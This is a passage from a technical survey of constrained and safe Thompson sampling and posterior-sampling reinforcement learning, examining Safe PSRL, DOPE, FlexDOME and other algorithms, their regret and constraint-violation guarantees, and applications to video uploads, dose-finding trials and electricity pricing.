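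The result in Box may also depend on tuning. The optimistic algorithms add a bonus for uncertainty, and its coefficient was 0.5 in Box but 0.01 in the Marsrover grids. The study doesn't report whether they would have left the safe route with a smaller bonus. The linear-program form of posterior sampling had no such coefficient.

Posterior sampling has a clearer advantage in computation. One of the optimistic algorithms searches over policies and transition probabilities together, which makes its optimization problem nonlinear. It was too slow for all but the smallest grid.

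In the 2024 tests on the same three types of grid, PSConRL had lower regret than all the optimistic algorithms tested. On the Marsrover grids, its violation was similar to C-UCRL's, which overestimates costs to stay safe. C-UCRL normally starts from a known safe policy, but here it had to explore with a random one, so the comparison doesn't show how well it protects against violations when it starts from a safe policy. The grids were fixed rather than drawn from the prior, which suggests that PSConRL can work well outside the Bayesian setting of its theorem.

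Agarwal and colleagues tested CMDP-PSRL on a queue with room for five customers, in 50 runs of 50,000 steps. Its average reward approached the optimum of 4.47. It did much better than an optimistic algorithm, though its results varied more from run to run.

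## Safe PSRL: tightening the constraint to keep violation bounded

Safe PSRL keeps the net excess cost below a constant, whereas under CMDP-PSRL and PSConRL it can grow like √T. Safe PSRL does this by planning for a stricter limit than the real one and relaxing that limit as data accumulate. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo introduced the algorithm in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) and published a peer-reviewed version as *A Safe Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2025).

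The process runs for K episodes of H steps, each starting from the same state. The learner knows the reward and cost of every action in every state, but not the transition probabilities. The expected total cost of an episode must not exceed C.

### A price on cost

In episode k, the learner takes four steps:

1. Draw transition probabilities p̂_k from the posterior.
2. Find the policy π_k with the highest expected total of r − (λ_k/η_k)c in the drawn model.
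3. Update the multiplier: λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + V_c(π_k; p̂_k) + ε_k − C).
4. Follow π_k for H steps and update the posterior.

The ratio λ_k/η_k is the weight the learner puts on cost relative to reward. At a weight of 2, the learner gives up as much as 2 units of expected reward to save one unit of expected cost. Step 3 raises the multiplier λ_k when the policy's cost in the drawn model is above the tightened limit, C − ε_k, and lowers it otherwise. The scale η_k = (C − c₀)H√k grows over time, so later updates change the weight less. Here c₀ is a cost below C that the learner knows some policy can achieve.

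Step 2 is ordinary dynamic programming, which always has a solution. When the sampled model is infeasible, CMDP-PSRL ignores the constraint, whereas Safe PSRL only increases the constraint's Lagrange multiplier.

With S states and A actions, the margin is, ignoring logarithms,

ε_k = 5H^(3/2) S√(A/k).

### How the margins absorb the errors

The theorem bounds the Bayesian regret in reward by order H^(5/2) S√(AK)/(C − c₀), up to logarithms. It also bounds the expected violation,

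E[Σ (V_c(π_k; p) − C)],

by a constant that doesn't depend on K. Here p stands for the true transition probabilities, and the expectation averages over models drawn from the prior as well as over the learner's random draws.

The proof for the violation begins with step 3, which implies that the cost of π_k in the drawn model exceeds C by at most λ_{k+1} − λ_k − ε_k. Adding this up over all episodes gives

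violation ≤ E[Σ (V_c(π_k; p) − V_c(π_k; p̂_k)) + λ_{K+1}] − Σ ε_k.

The first sum contains the errors in predicting the cost of the learner's own policies and is of order √K, as in unconstrained PSRL. The multiplier is also of order √K, because a very large multiplier makes the learner choose a policy with nearly the lowest cost in the drawn model. That policy's cost is at most c₀, so once ε_k is below (C − c₀)/2, the multiplier falls by at least (C − c₀)/4 per episode on average. The margins also add up to order √K, with a large enough constant to cancel the other two terms, leaving only a contribution from the early episodes.

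Tightening the limit reduces reward. One policy that meets the tightened limit follows the best safe policy except in a share ε_k/(C − c₀) of episodes, when it switches to a policy of cost c₀. It loses at most ε_k H/(C − c₀) in expected reward per episode, and summing these losses produces the factor of 1/(C − c₀) in the regret bound.

### Safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

The violation in this theorem is a signed sum, so an episode whose cost is 1 below the limit cancels one whose cost is 1 above it. Averaging over the prior also lets safe behaviour in likely models offset violations in unlikely ones. Total violation, here summed over episodes, allows neither kind of offset.

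*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) illustrates the difference with a cost that alternates between e above the limit and e below it. The signed sum of these deviations never exceeds e, but the total violation after T rounds is eT/2. The paper is about contextual bandits, but Safe PSRL can produce the same pattern.

Suppose each episode has a single step. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has a reward and cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. The best safe policy picks A with probability 0.5, which puts the expected cost at the limit. Safe PSRL doesn't find this policy, because dynamic programming returns a single best action. The learner plays A whenever the Lagrange multiplier on the cost is below 1, which raises the multiplier, then plays B until the multiplier falls below 1 again.

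With c₀ = 0 and logarithms ignored, it plays A in about 486,000 of the first million episodes. Each of these exceeds the limit by 0.5, so total violation is about 243,000 and keeps growing in proportion to K. The signed sum is about −14,000, which is within the guarantee. The learner knows the whole problem from the start, so none of this violation comes from uncertainty. The theorem offers weaker protection than "bounded constraint violation" suggests.

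### How large the constant is

With H = 5, five states, two actions and C − c₀ = 1, the margin is about 395/√k. In the first episode it is 395, although no episode can have a cost above 5. The margin stays above the available slack of 1 until about episode 156,000, so until then there may be no policy that meets the tightened limit.

During this time the learner mostly ignores reward. The exception is the first episode, when the multiplier is zero, so the learner ignores cost and may break the limit. The first update adds almost 400 to the multiplier. In the second episode the weight on cost relative to reward is above 50, and the learner would give up all 5 units of possible reward to save 0.1 in expected cost. From then on it plays nearly the lowest-cost policy in each drawn model. These policies are safe if the drawn model is accurate enough, but the learner has no confidence set to check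 that accuracy.

The algorithm also stays cautious after the margin that made it cautious is gone. If the lowest-cost policy has a cost of exactly c₀, the multiplier keeps rising until episode 156,000, when it reaches about 156,000. It then falls by less than 1 per episode, so it doesn't return to an ordinary level until roughly episode 600,000. If the lowest-cost policy earns 1 less per episode than the best safe policy, the regret by then is about 600,000.

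The constant in the violation bound is just as large. Its main term is N(H − C), where N is the number of episodes until ε_k falls to half the slack:

N = 100H³S²A/(C − c₀)².

(The paper has 80 in place of 100, which is slightly too small for this condition.) In the example, N is 625,000. No episode can exceed the limit by more than H − C, so the bound allows the worst possible violation in each of the first 625,000 episodes and is uninformative for a shorter run.

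All these figures omit a logarithmic factor that the proof requires because the factor appears in the bound on the prediction errors. If the margins include it, ε_k stays above the slack until about episode 3.3 million.

A sharper analysis might allow smaller margins. Kalagarla and colleagues note that an independent Dirichlet prior would improve the bound on the prediction errors by a factor of √S, reducing 156,000 to about 31,000. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that unconstrained PSRL achieves the best possible rate for regret in reward under any prior. If the same rate also holds for errors in predicted cost, which that result does not cover, Safe PSRL may not need the Dirichlet prior.

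Some of the delay is unavoidable. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies how many episodes a learner needs to find a policy within e of the best safe one. If the final policy may exceed the limit by e, about SAH³/e² episodes are enough. If it must stay within the limit, the number rises to SAH⁵/(e²ζ²), which matches a known lower bound. Here ζ is the largest available safety margin. With e = 0.5 and ζ = 1, the example needs about 5,000 episodes in the first case and 125,000 in the second, ignoring constants and logarithms.

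### What the learner must know in advance

Safe PSRL doesn't need a known safe policy, which Kalagarla and colleagues present as an advantage. But it does need the number c₀ and the stronger Slater condition from the previous section, which requires a policy with cost at most c₀ in every model the prior allows. They call this condition necessary for the problem to be feasible, but feasibility only requires that some policy meet the limit C in the real model.

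The assumption is still weaker than knowing a safe policy, because a policy that is safe in one model may be unsafe in another. Suppose a robot must take one of two corridors, one of which leads to a hazard, and the learner doesn't know which. Each possible model has one safe corridor, so the assumption holds with c₀ = 0. But neither corridor is safe in both models, so the learner may choose the wrong one.

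The easiest way to justify c₀ is to name one policy, such as doing nothing, whose cost is at most c₀ in every model. But the learner then has a known safe policy, so the advantage of not needing one disappears. Without such a policy, the designer must choose a prior that excludes every model in which no policy has cost at most c₀. For the server in the previous section, where attempts to rest succeed with probability θ, the equivalent assumption with c₀ = 0.55 would rule out every θ below 0.82.

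*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed OptPess-PrimalDual, which also works without a known safe policy. It tightens the limit and updates a multiplier in almost the same way as Safe PSRL, but adds optimistic bonuses to its estimates instead of drawing a model. The learner must know c₀, but a policy that achieves it has to exist only in the real model. The violation bound again applies to a signed sum, but it holds with high probability for any fixed model, rather than on average over a prior. Safe PSRL's main theoretical improvement over OptPess-PrimalDual is a regret bound smaller by a factor of √(HS).

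### OptPess-LP and DOPE: starting from a safe policy

A learner that does know a safe policy can aim for hard enforcement, in which no episode's expected cost exceeds C. Liu and colleagues' other algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts by collecting data with the safe policy. It inflates every cost estimate to allow for uncertainty about both the costs and the transitions. Once the safe policy's inflated cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and C, the algorithm starts choosing among all policies whose inflated cost is at most C.

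The tightened constraint may exclude the best safe policy. OptPess-LP compensates by adding a bonus to the rewards of rarely tried actions. The bonus scales with 1/(C − c₀), so it is large when the slack C − c₀ is small. Safe-LTS enlarges its noise for the same reason.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) found that OptPess-LP is so cautious in practice that it keeps returning to the safe policy. Their algorithm, DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration), adds a second source of optimism. After an opening phase with the safe policy, it searches over policies and plausible transition models together and picks the pair with the best result. The most favourable model may be wrong about the policy's cost, but the inflation is large enough to cover that error, so with probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy the learner uses is safe.

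Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the opening phase lasts about S²AH⁴/(C − c₀)² episodes, or 31,250 in the example above. The corresponding bound for OptPess-LP is S times as large.

| Algorithm | Known in advance | Constraint guarantee | Regret bound, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe PSRL | c₀, valid for every model in the prior | Signed sum bounded on average over the prior | H^(5/2) S√(AK)/(C − c₀) |
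| OptPess-PrimalDual | c₀ | Signed sum bounded with high probability | H³S^(3/2)√(AK)/(C − c₀) |
| OptPess-LP | A safe policy and its cost c₀ | No violation, with high probability | H³S^(3/2)√(AK)/(C − c₀) |
| DOPE | A safe policy and its cost c₀ | No violation, with high probability | H³S√(AK)/(C − c₀) |

Hard enforcement thus adds little to these regret bounds. Safe PSRL's bound is only a factor of √H smaller than DOPE's, and it holds on average over the prior, whereas DOPE's holds for any fixed model.

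Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptPess-LP on a small problem with three states and on a simulated media-streaming service, with 20 runs of each. Both had zero total violation, but DOPE stopped using the safe policy much sooner and had far lower regret. An optimistic algorithm without inflated costs learned fastest on the streaming problem but had a large total violation.

### The streaming experiment with Safe PSRL

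Kalagarla and colleagues compared Safe PSRL with DOPE on a version of the streaming problem. In each of 10 steps, a base station sends data to a device at a fast or a slow speed, and a packet arrives with probability 0.9 at the fast speed and 0.1 at the slow one. The device stores up to 10 packets, and the aim is to avoid an empty buffer. Each use of the fast speed adds 1 to the cost, which is limited to 5 per episode. DOPE started from the best policy with a cost of at most 1, and Safe PSRL used c₀ = 1.

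Over 400,000 episodes, Safe PSRL had much lower regret than DOPE, which kept using its safe policy for a very long time and so built up regret almost linearly. The transition probabilities were fixed rather than drawn from the prior, so this result doesn't depend on the averaging in the theorem.

However, Kalagarla and colleagues multiplied every ε_k by 0.05, which greatly shortened Safe PSRL's cautious phase. Ignoring logarithms, the original margin would have exceeded the slack of 4 until about episode 378,000, nearly the whole run, while the scaled margin exceeded it only until about episode 950. The scaled margins are too small to cancel the prediction errors in the proof, so the theorem doesn't apply to the tested version.

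The paper mentions no similar adjustment for DOPE, whose formula gives an opening phase of about 151,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The experiment is good evidence that posterior sampling with a modest margin works well here, but a less cautious DOPE might have done well too.

The evidence on safety is harder to interpret. A few of the first policies broke the limit because the multiplier started at zero. After that, the cumulative signed violation was negative almost throughout. But it was also negative in the example with actions A and B, where nearly half the episodes broke the limit, so a negative sum is not enough to infer, as Kalagarla and colleagues do, that the learner met the constraint in almost all episodes. The streaming problem has many policies with similar costs, so the learner may have exceeded the limit only slightly when it switched between them, but confirming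 this would require a plot of total violation.

The problem also gives little support to the claim about safe policies. Cost depends only on the chosen speed, so always using the slow speed has zero cost in every possible model. Safe PSRL didn't use this policy, but the assumption about c₀ holds under the test's Dirichlet prior because the policy exists.

### Bounding total violation

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) identifies the same weakness in the proofs for Safe PSRL and OptPess-PrimalDual. Both proofs use the sum of the margins to offset the sum of the errors, which doesn't prevent violations in individual episodes.

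In each late episode, FlexDOME keeps the margin at least as large as the error bound. It also rewards randomness in the policy and penalises a large multiplier. These changes make the policy settle instead of swinging between safe and unsafe actions. Total violation is then at most a constant, up to logarithmic factors, and the learner doesn't need a known safe policy.

FlexDOME's drawback is a regret bound of order K^(5/6). For a million episodes this is 100,000 before constants, compared with 1,000 for √K. Its margin shrinks like k^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes, while halving Safe PSRL's margin takes four times as many.

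In simulations with 20 states, FlexDOME kept violations near zero while two other multiplier methods oscillated around the limit. FlexDOME also oscillated when Zuo and colleagues removed the terms that stabilise the policy and the multiplier. But they had multiplied the margin by 0.00001 to avoid excessive caution, so the tests are much better evidence for the stabilising terms than for the margin in the theorem.

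Other algorithms accept some growth in total violation. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) bounds it by order √K, up to logarithmic factors, when costs are random. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) changes the multiplier to accumulate only estimated violations, so safe episodes can no longer cancel them.

Pandit and colleagues' learner chooses a new multiplier in each round instead of accumulating one over time. It uses the smallest multiplier that keeps the estimated cost within the limit. If the estimated cost would jump past the limit at that multiplier, the learner randomises between the choices on either side of the jump. In the earlier example, with accurate cost estimates, it would play A with probability of about one half in every round, so the expected cost would stay at 0.5.

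In tests on choosing controllers for a simulated drone and a simulated building, total violation was six to nine times lower than with methods that accumulate a multiplier. However, the algorithm handles only bandits with changing contexts, and it explores by favouring actions with good estimates rather than by posterior sampling. FlexDOME doesn't use posterior sampling either and relies on optimistic bonuses instead.

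## Constrained Thompson sampling in practice

By 2019, Facebook had tested a constrained form of Thompson sampling on live video uploads. The service has to choose an upload quality for each video. Higher quality makes the file larger and slower to send, so the connection is more likely to fail and the user is more likely to give up. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (Daulton, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes TS-ASC, an algorithm designed to raise quality without making uploads less reliable than under the existing policy.

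### One draw for the new action and the baseline

For each upload, the learner sees 39 features, such as the device, the type of connection and the file size, and chooses among four qualities: 360p, 480p, 720p and 1080p. The baseline b is the quality that the existing policy would choose. The learner's choice a must satisfy

P(success | x, a) ≥ (1 − α) P(success | x, b)

for every upload x. This is a per-round baseline constraint on a separate safety measure, as in SCLTS-BF. Daulton and colleagues rejected a cumulative constraint because it would let the service make high-quality uploads less reliable as long as the others made up for it.

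SCLTS-BF tests actions with a confidence set, but TS-ASC uses a single draw. The learner samples one model that predicts both the reward and the success probability, keeps every action that meets the constraint in that model, and plays the one with the highest sampled reward. Suppose α = 0.02, the baseline is 480p, and the sampled success probabilities are 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.90, from the lowest quality to the highest. The floor is 0.98 × 0.96 ≈ 0.941, so 720p, at 0.94, narrowly fails. It would pass if the next draw put it at 0.95 and left the others unchanged.

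The baseline always passes the test when the sampled probabilities are positive, so the learner has a fallback. But a single draw doesn't guarantee that the other actions are safe. Daulton and colleagues prove no bound on regret or violations. They expect the estimates to become accurate if the reward and the safety measure are correlated, and leave the proof to future work.

The video application only has to model whether an upload succeeds, because the quality of a successful upload is known in advance. A neural network reduces the features to four numbers, and a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, which here amounts to Bayesian regression on those numbers, gives the posterior. The network stays fixed at that stage, so the draws don't reflect uncertainty about the network.

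A failed upload earns 0, a successful one at 360p earns 1, and each step up in quality adds a small bonus. The largest bonuses tested were 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, so a successful 1080p upload earns at most 1.12. With those values, a learner without the constraint would switch from 360p to 1080p even if doing so cut the success probability by a tenth.

### Synthetic and live results

Daulton and colleagues first compared TS-ASC with two adaptations of CLUCB on 1,000 simulated problems with 100 actions and four features. One adaptation had a cumulative constraint and the other a per-round constraint. The cumulative version had low regret, but for larger α it broke the per-round limit more than 40% of the time. The per-round version never broke the limit but rarely moved far from the baseline. TS-ASC had far lower regret than the per-round version. It broke the limit slightly more often early on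 and only occasionally later.

These problems may have been easy for a single-draw rule, because a single draw is least reliable for actions near the safety limit and the final choices were on average far from it. At α = 0.1, the safety measure was allowed to fall 10% below the baseline, but in the last 100 rounds it averaged 22% above the baseline. With a tighter α of 0.0001, it averaged 31% above.

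For the live system, they tuned α with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past test results and uses it to choose the next setting to try. Each trial was an A/B test on real uploads, comparing the existing policy with the one produced by a value of α between 0 and 0.06 and a set of bonuses. The goal was to maximise the share of 1080p videos uploaded at full quality without lowering average reliability.

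Every policy from ordinary Thompson sampling reduced reliability, while many TS-ASC settings improved both quality and reliability. According to the fitted model, reliability didn't fall when α was close to 0, whatever the bonus for 1080p. With a larger α and a larger bonus, quality rose and reliability fell. The paper plots these results without a table of effect sizes.

This is field evidence, but only about average reliability. An A/B test can't show whether each upload met its own limit, because each upload is observed under only one policy. The tuning also exposed some users to settings that made uploads less reliable. That may be acceptable when the harm is a failed upload, but a hospital could hardly tune a toxicity limit this way.

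*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) handles the case where the baseline's outcome is unseen. The method uses past data from the baseline policy to compute an upper bound on what the baseline would have achieved, then compares each new action's outcome with that bound. It limits the share of rounds that violate the constraint to a level the user chooses. It isn't a form of Thompson sampling. The main experiments used a chemistry simulator and film ratings.

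### Dose-finding trials

Early cancer trials often look for the maximum tolerated dose. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) defines this as the dose whose probability of toxicity is closest to a target. Thompson sampling suits this goal because it needs only a definition of the best dose, whereas the usual confidence-bound methods need a reward to maximise. The target is not a strict limit. If it is 30%, a dose that harms 33% of patients is better by this definition than one that harms 25%.

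Their model assumes that toxicity rises with the dose:

p_k = 1/(1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁u_k)).

Here p_k is the toxicity of dose k, β₀ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 100, and β₁ has an exponential prior with mean 1, so it is always positive. Doctors guess each dose's toxicity, and the values u_k are set so that the model reproduces those guesses when β₀ and β₁ equal their prior means. For guesses of 6%, 12%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, u_k runs from −2.75 to 0. The prior is still very wide, with about a 40% chance that even the lowest dose harms more than half of patients. The guesses therefore mainly determine how the doses relate to each other, and data from a few patients can greatly change the estimated overall level of toxicity.

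Ordinary Thompson sampling gives each dose with its posterior probability of being the best one, so it may jump straight to a high dose. The restricted version, TS_A, allows a dose only if it passes two tests:

1. Someone has already received it, or it is the lowest dose that nobody has received.
2. The posterior probability that it is more toxic than the best dose is at most 0.8.

Suppose six doses have posterior probabilities 0.10, 0.40, 0.35, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 of being the best. Dose 4 is too high with probability 0.85, which is above the cut-off of 0.8, so TS_A excludes it and all higher doses. If patients have already received dose 3, TS_A chooses among the first three doses with probabilities 0.12, 0.47 and 0.41. The cut-off is lenient, since a dose can stay in the trial even when it is probably too high. The lowest dose always passes both tests, so it is the fallback even if it is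 too toxic.

Aziz and colleagues simulated 2,000 trials in each of nine scenarios, with six doses, 36 patients and a target toxicity of 30%. They compared TS_A with two standard designs. The "3+3" design gives a dose to three patients at a time and moves up if few enough have toxic effects. The continual reassessment method (CRM) uses the same Bayesian model as TS_A but always gives the dose that currently looks best. They also tested independent Thompson sampling, which learns about each dose separately, and TS(ε), which makes at most 50 draws, stopping when it selects a dose whose estimated toxicity is within 0.05 of that of the CRM's choice.

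The table shows the case where the six doses harm 10%, 15%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% of patients. The third dose is the best, and "too high" means any dose above it.

| Design | Trials recommending the best dose | Trials recommending a dose that is too high | Patients given a dose that is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 30.8% | 35.2% | Not reported |
| CRM | 60.6% | 23.3% | 26.4% |
| Independent Thompson sampling | 26.8% | 26.5% | 39.8% |
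| Thompson sampling with the dose model | 58.5% | 19.6% | 28.5% |
| TS(ε) | 59.4% | 22.9% | 22.3% |
| TS_A | 51.9% | 33.3% | 15.8% |

TS_A gave about six of the 36 patients a dose that was too high, compared with nine or ten under the CRM. But it recommended such a dose at the end of the trial more often than the CRM did, probably because it had collected less data on the high doses. Avoiding high doses during the trial may therefore shift some of the risk to patients in the next one.

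In every situation that had a dose above the best one, TS_A gave too high a dose to fewer patients than the CRM did. Its recommendations were more accurate than the CRM's in five of the nine situations, though in two of those the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. On average, the CRM recommended the best dose in about 56% of trials and TS_A in about 54%.

The regret theorem covers only independent Thompson sampling, which in most situations did little better than choosing a dose at random. Under the theorem, the number of patients who receive a given wrong dose grows only logarithmically with the size of the trial. But in the example, the main term of this bound for the dose that harms 45% of patients is about 72, twice the number of patients in the trial. Neither the dose model nor the admissible set has a guarantee of this kind.

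Aziz and colleagues also simulated trials of 60 patients for drugs whose benefit levels off above some dose. The aim was to find the lowest dose with the greatest benefit among those that harm at most 35% of patients. In this setting, TS_A excludes a dose if the posterior probability that it exceeds this limit is above 0.9, or if it has been tried on enough patients and seems ineffective. The trial can also stop early. When every dose was too toxic, TS_A stopped 99.5% of trials early, compared with 90.1% for an earlier adaptive design. When the best dose was exactly at the limit, TS_A recommended it in only 14% of trials, compared with 25% for the earlier design. However, the earlier design also recommended a dose above the limit in more than a third of trials, while TS_A did so in about 4%.

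Later work has used only simulations or existing trial data. *Stochastically Constrained Best Arm Identification with Thompson Sampling* (2025) applies a related method to simulated doses of secukinumab, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. The method is designed to identify the best safe dose as reliably as possible, and the ideal allocation for this purpose gives that dose to only about half the patients.

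In *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025) draw separate models for a drug's benefit and its safety, then choose the dose with the best weighted sum of the two. This rule has no safety limit, so if benefit has a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, one extra point of benefit can make up for a loss of 2.3 points of safety. They prove that the confidence intervals for the drug's benefit remain valid in large samples even if the model used to assign doses is wrong. They also applied the method to data from a real alopecia trial, and the results agreed with the trial's findings, but the algorithm did not assign the patients' doses.

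### Electricity prices under grid limits

Electricity companies can use prices to shift demand, for example to hours with plenty of wind power. But if too many electric cars start charging when the price falls, they can overload a power line. *Constrained Thompson Sampling for Real-Time Electricity Pricing with Grid Reliability Constraints* (Tucker, Moradipari and Alizadeh, 2019) proposes an algorithm for learning how customers respond to prices while keeping voltages and power flows within their limits.

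In the test, the company sets a high or low price for each of six periods a day, which gives 64 possible price plans. An unknown parameter θ* describes how customers respond. The learner starts with ten equally likely candidates for θ*, one of which is correct. It also knows which types of charging demand exist and assumes that each type follows the cheapest schedule that meets its needs. Each grid limit must hold with probability at least 1 − μ under θ*.

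The first version of the algorithm checks the limits using a single draw, which, as Tucker and colleagues point out, could cause many violations early on. Their second version still uses the draw to choose the price plan with the best expected result, but checks the limits using the whole posterior. For each limit, the probability of a violation, averaged over all candidates, must be at most ν.

Because this is an average over the candidates, the true chance of a violation can be as high as ν/m, where m is the posterior probability of the correct candidate. On the first day of the test, ν and m are both 0.1, so the ratio is 1, and a price plan that is certain to overload a line under θ* could pass if it is safe under the other nine candidates. Once m reaches 0.95, the true chance is at most 10.5%.

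The safety theorem deals with this by requiring a much smaller ν. Under further assumptions, the posterior probability of θ* never falls below a certain level, with high probability. That level is at most the prior probability, 0.1 here, so a target of μ = 0.05 requires ν to be at most 0.005. The simulations used ν = 0.1, which doesn't meet the theorem's condition for any μ below 1. The regret theorem applies only to the first version, so neither theorem covers the system as tested.

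Tucker and colleagues simulated a year of prices on a model of a real distribution network in Illinois. At the location they examined most closely, the learner chose no suboptimal price plan after day 130 and gave θ* a probability above 95% by day 180. Ordinary Thompson sampling often broke the grid limits in the early days, but the constrained version avoided this. Lowering ν increased regret, because the learner had to choose more cautious prices. The learner never found the best price plan when its model had 10 types of charging demand instead of the 20 in the simulation.

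The algorithm has no fallback price plan. Tucker and colleagues rely on protective equipment, such as relays, to prevent physical damage if a limit is violated. In a separate comparison, they used prices high enough to prevent any violation, and such prices could have served as a fallback.

### Later deployments

*TSMOO* (Kalagarla, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, adapts constrained Thompson sampling to experiments with several objectives. LinkedIn chooses which marketing emails to send by combining Thompson sampling with a linear program that handles constraints. The company put the system into production after it improved several business measures in online A/B tests.

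Thompson sampling has also run in a registered clinical trial, though for a much less risky decision than a drug dose. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes Oralytics, which decides when to send prompts that encourage people at risk of dental disease to look after their teeth. Its safeguards protect the running of the trial and do not include an explicit cost limit. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that at each decision the system produces a schedule for the full 70 days of the trial, so the app has a plan to follow if a later update fails. The system also keeps the probability of each action within a fixed range, which lets the algorithm keep learning and makes the data easier to analyse.

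## What a known safe action must provide

A fallback protects people only if someone knows beforehand that it is safe. A learner that must never break a cost limit needs this knowledge in its first round, when it has no data.

### Two possible worlds

Suppose there are two treatments, A and B, and the limit on expected cost is 0.4. In one possible world, A has a cost of 1 and B a cost of 0. In the other, the costs are reversed. If the learner chooses A with probability p in the first round, it breaks the limit with probability p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, so in at least one of them the probability is at least one half. This applies to every rule, including Thompson sampling, because without data the choice can't depend on which world is real.

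A prior reduces the risk of harm only on average. A learner that is 99% sure treatment A is the harmless one will usually choose it, and if the prior is right, the chance of harm is about 1%. But if A is actually harmful, the same learner is very likely to break the safety limit.

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" because the constraint applies from the first round. This is slightly too strong when the guarantee allows a failure probability δ. If exactly one of 100 treatments is harmful, a learner that picks one at random and keeps to it is safe with probability 99%. The learner needs a first choice that is safe with probability at least 1 − δ in every environment consistent with what is known at the start, which usually means it needs a known safe action.

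### Getting from one safe action to others

A known safe action is of little use if it reveals nothing about the alternatives. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that hard enforcement of the limit is impossible for separate arms, even when one arm is known to be safe. Playing that arm gives no information about the others, and the first trial of any other arm may break the limit, so the learner can only repeat the safe arm.

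Intermediate actions solve this problem. Suppose the safe action has an expected cost of c₀, no action costs more than 1, and costs are linear. If the learner moves a share ρ of the way from the safe action to an untested one, the expected cost is at most (1 − ρ)c₀ + ρ. This is within the limit C if

ρ ≤ (C − c₀)/(1 − c₀).

With c₀ = 0.4 and C = 0.5, the learner can go one-sixth of the way without any data, but with c₀ = 0.5 it can't move at all. The known safe action therefore needs a positive safety margin, and the action set must contain the intermediate actions. Khezeli and Bitar require the same kind of margin when the constraint is a minimum reward, because the learner can explore near the baseline only if that minimum is below the baseline's known reward.

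If costs are not linear, a small step can have a large effect. Pacchiano and colleagues note that some safe actions may then be impossible to explore safely. For such problems they limit only the average cost of a randomised choice, and *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) also uses a baseline in this way. The formula for ρ still applies, but ρ is now a probability. In the example, one in six patients of a given type could receive the untested treatment at full strength, even if its expected cost is 1, well above the limit. The average cost for that type of patient would still meet the limit.

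### What each method knows in advance

The weakest assumption is that some acceptable policy exists. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2026) uses assumptions of this kind. Its learner maximises an adjustable combination of reward and cost, and can break the limit while it learns. The table compares this method with others, including LC-LUCB, which Pacchiano and colleagues developed for a limit on every action.

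| Method | What the learner knows in advance | Safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-LTS | Action 0 has zero cost, so its margin is C | No violation in any round |
| LC-LUCB | An action that is safe in every round, with its cost and reward | No violation in any round |
| S-COLTS | A safe action with a positive margin of unknown size | No violation in any round |
| SCLTS | A baseline action and its reward in each round | Every action earns at least 1 − α of the baseline's reward |
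| CLUCB | A baseline policy and its reward in each round | Total reward stays above 1 − α of the baseline's total |
| DOPE | A safe policy and its expected cost | No episode's expected cost exceeds the limit |
| Safe PSRL | A cost below the limit that some policy achieves in every model the prior allows | Signed sum of violations is bounded, on average over the prior |
| E-COLTS | Some action has a positive margin | Total violation of order √T |
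| R-COLTS | Some safe action exists | Total violation of order √T |
| Sarkar and Sinha | Some policy never exceeds the limit, even in realised cost | Expected signed sum of violations of order √T for linear models |

All the guarantees except those of Safe PSRL and of Sarkar and Sinha hold with high probability.

Every method in the table that rules out violations of a cost limit needs a specified safe action or policy, but knowing the safe action's margin and reward matters less. S-COLTS gives the same guarantee as LC-LUCB without being given either value. LC-LUCB does not need them either if it starts by playing the safe action repeatedly.

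### Why a small margin is expensive

A correctly chosen safe action can still be a poor starting point. In 2020, Pacchiano and colleagues proved that, for K arms and a sufficiently long horizon, every algorithm has a regret of at least

max{√((K − 1)T)/27, 1/(6Γ²)}

on some problem. The limit here applies to the average cost of a randomised choice. The √T term is there even without a constraint, and the other term comes from the margin Γ of the known safe arm.

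A simplified version of their proof needs three arms:

| Arm | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.125 | C − Γ |
| Tempting | 1 | C + 2Γ |
| Doubtful | 0.5 | C + 2Γ or C − Γ |

If the doubtful arm has the higher cost, the best policy plays the safe arm two-thirds of the time and the tempting arm one-third, for an average reward of 0.42. If it has the lower cost, the best policy replaces the safe arm with it, which raises the average to 0.67. The learner must play the doubtful arm to find out which case it is in.

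The two possible costs differ by 3Γ. With a noise scale of 1, telling them apart takes at least about 1/(9Γ²) plays, which is 11 for Γ = 0.1 and 1,100 for Γ = 0.01. If the doubtful arm has the higher cost, each of these plays leaves less room under the limit for the tempting arm, and so loses 0.5 in reward. The regret is therefore at least about 1/(18Γ²).

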